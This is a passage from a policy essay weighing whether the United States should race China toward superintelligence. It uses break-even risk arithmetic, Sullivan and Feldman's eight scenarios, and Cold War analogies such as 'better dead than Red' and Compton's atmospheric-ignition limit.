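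*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the team behind the KU Leuven model, also finds that a race is most likely when the two countries are almost level. In their model, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither country can be sure a sprint would win anything. Politicians who talk as if superintelligence were certain may therefore be encouraging the race.

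### Eight possible worlds

The right numbers for any of these models depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, which Kritik Bakış reprinted, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman organise the uncertainty around three questions. Can AI progress to superintelligence, or will it stay powerful but limited and uneven? Is it hard or easy to copy a breakthrough? Is China racing to have the best AI, or mostly using and copying what others invent? The answers combine into eight worlds:

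| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and seek mutual restraint, though it would be fragile |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down enough for safety to keep up |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
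| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences, or consider holding back |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily in research and industry, and spread AI widely |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to concentrate on safety and public benefits |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Keep up with China and get American systems into use abroad first |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete mainly on adoption, as countries did over 5G |

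Under the break-even formula, the case for accepting grave risks is strongest in World 1, where losing might be permanent and racing might prevent it. But a preventive attack and a loss of control are also most likely there, so even in World 1 those risks aren't automatically worth accepting. In World 2, racing hardly reduces the chance of losing because China isn't trying to win. In World 3, losing does less lasting harm because the loser can soon copy the winner, though a few months of weakness could still be dangerous. In the last four worlds, losing is harmful but usually reversible.

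World 1 requires three things to be true. If they were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, World 1 would have a 12.5 per cent chance. But they aren't independent, because China is more likely to race if its leaders believe superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would start racing almost overnight.

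World 1 could be so bad that even a small chance of it justifies some preparation. Sullivan and Feldman recommend planning for the most likely world while making sure the policy wouldn't be ruinous in the others. They favour measures that work in several worlds and that a government can reverse. Better security at laboratories meets both criteria, because it slows theft and the country loses little if superintelligence never comes. A Manhattan Project meets them much less well. If the United States began one in World 2, China might react by racing, and might not stop if the United States later cancelled the project.

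These worlds leave out whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that this might become a new question if superintelligence comes within reach. But it already matters as much as the other three questions to anyone deciding whether to race, because a country that won in World 1 and lost control of its system would have gained nothing.

### Losses that last and losses that end

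The formula represents the harm from losing as a single number, which hides whether the loss would be permanent. Communist governments ruled Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia for about forty years. Many people suffered and died under them, which nothing could undo, but the countries regained their freedom in 1989. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in those countries in 1962, nobody would have been left to regain that freedom.

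Tyranny supported by AI might last much longer than past tyrannies, as Aschenbrenner fears, but it would have to be very secure to last for ever. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving would be about 90 per cent. Anyone who equates a Chinese victory with extinction is therefore making a claim about how long the regime would last as well as how cruel it would be.

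A loss of control could fall short of extinction, and most people might survive even a large nuclear war. So irreversible outcomes aren't confined to one of the two risks. A fair comparison would separate each risk into outcomes people could recover from and outcomes they couldn't, then give the second group extra weight.

### People who have no say

About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States. They would share the danger of an American race, but most of them would gain much less than Americans from an American victory. Suppose losing the race would harm an American 40 per cent as much as a catastrophe would, and a Brazilian only 10 per cent as much. With the original numbers, the American should want the United States to race and the Brazilian should want it to hold back, even if they agree about every probability.

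Governments that count only their own losses will take too many risks. In Tan's two-player game, a disaster does twice as much harm as each player counts, because each ignores the harm to the other. If other countries are included, each player ignores a much larger share of the harm.

Accepting a danger for yourself is different from imposing it on others. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was far more powerful than its designers expected, and the fallout sickened people on Rongelap Atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. American officials thought the tests made the free world safer, and they may have been right, but the islanders had no real say in taking the risk. An AI race would put everyone in a position similar to the islanders'.

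Restraint can impose risks too. If the United States held back and China used a lead in AI to conquer Taiwan, the Taiwanese wouldn't have agreed to that either. So the lack of consent is not a decisive objection to racing, but it does oblige the United States to count foreigners' losses, choose less dangerous ways of protecting itself when it can, and consult the countries it says it is defending.

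Even Americans have had little chance to decide whether superintelligence should be developed. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of them said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was both scientific agreement and "strong public buy-in". A secret government project would make public buy-in almost impossible.

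### Probabilities nobody can measure

There are no past races to superintelligence from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with house fires. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But they also say that typical estimates for extinction itself are around 5 per cent. We can't tell from surveys alone whether these estimates are accurate.

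Tan cites economists who argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the worst outcomes are both catastrophic and deeply uncertain, and that such cases call for strong precautions. This is good advice for a government facing a single danger, but it is less helpful to one that fears both an AI disaster and permanent subjugation, because a precaution against either may make the other more likely.

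The break-even formula can still be useful with ranges. Suppose racing cuts the chance of losing by 5 to 20 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 to 10. The break-even point could then be anywhere from 5 per cent of a catastrophe (1 divided by 20) to 200 per cent (10 divided by 5). If losing would be less than 5 per cent as bad as a catastrophe, racing is wrong throughout these ranges, which rules out taking such risks for export markets. Racing is right throughout them only for someone who thinks losing would be more than twice as bad as a catastrophe. Anyone whose view falls between these limits has to defend particular numbers within the ranges to show whether racing is right.

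### "Better dead than Red"

Some people think defeat can be worse than catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams so hostile that they would prefer an AI disaster to a rival's success, but leave such teams out of their model. During the Cold War, Americans who felt this way about communism said "better dead than Red", and campaigners for nuclear disarmament replied "better Red than dead".

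Bertrand Russell, who had once suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war, wrote in 1958 that if there were no other choice, Communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction. The American philosopher Sidney Hook answered that there was another choice. He thought a free country willing to fight had the best chance of avoiding both, while one that announced it would rather surrender would invite threats.

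The Cold War partly supports Hook, because the West avoided both nuclear war and Soviet rule. But it doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, because people can survive a dangerous policy through luck, as they may have done in the Cuban missile crisis. Hook's policy also relied on weapons that gave neither side much to gain by striking first. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm the other, willingness to fight would be much less likely to keep the peace.

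The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar question during the Second World War, when scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. If the bomb had reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points, that limit would imply he considered extinction more than 30,000 times as bad as Nazi rule.

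The scientists concluded that the explosion was safe in this respect, so nobody had to apply the limit. By the time they tested the bomb in July 1945, Germany had surrendered. The project had begun partly out of fear of a German bomb but continued after that danger was gone, and an AI race might be just as hard to stop.

Governments usually choose between probabilities, whereas both slogans assume a choice between two certainties. Someone who thinks defeat would be half as bad as catastrophe would rather be Red than dead, but should still race in the original example, where the break-even point is a third. Conversely, a person who would rather be dead than Red, because they think defeat would be one and a half times as bad as catastrophe, should still refuse to race if racing cut the chance of losing by only 5 points and raised the chance of catastrophe by 10.
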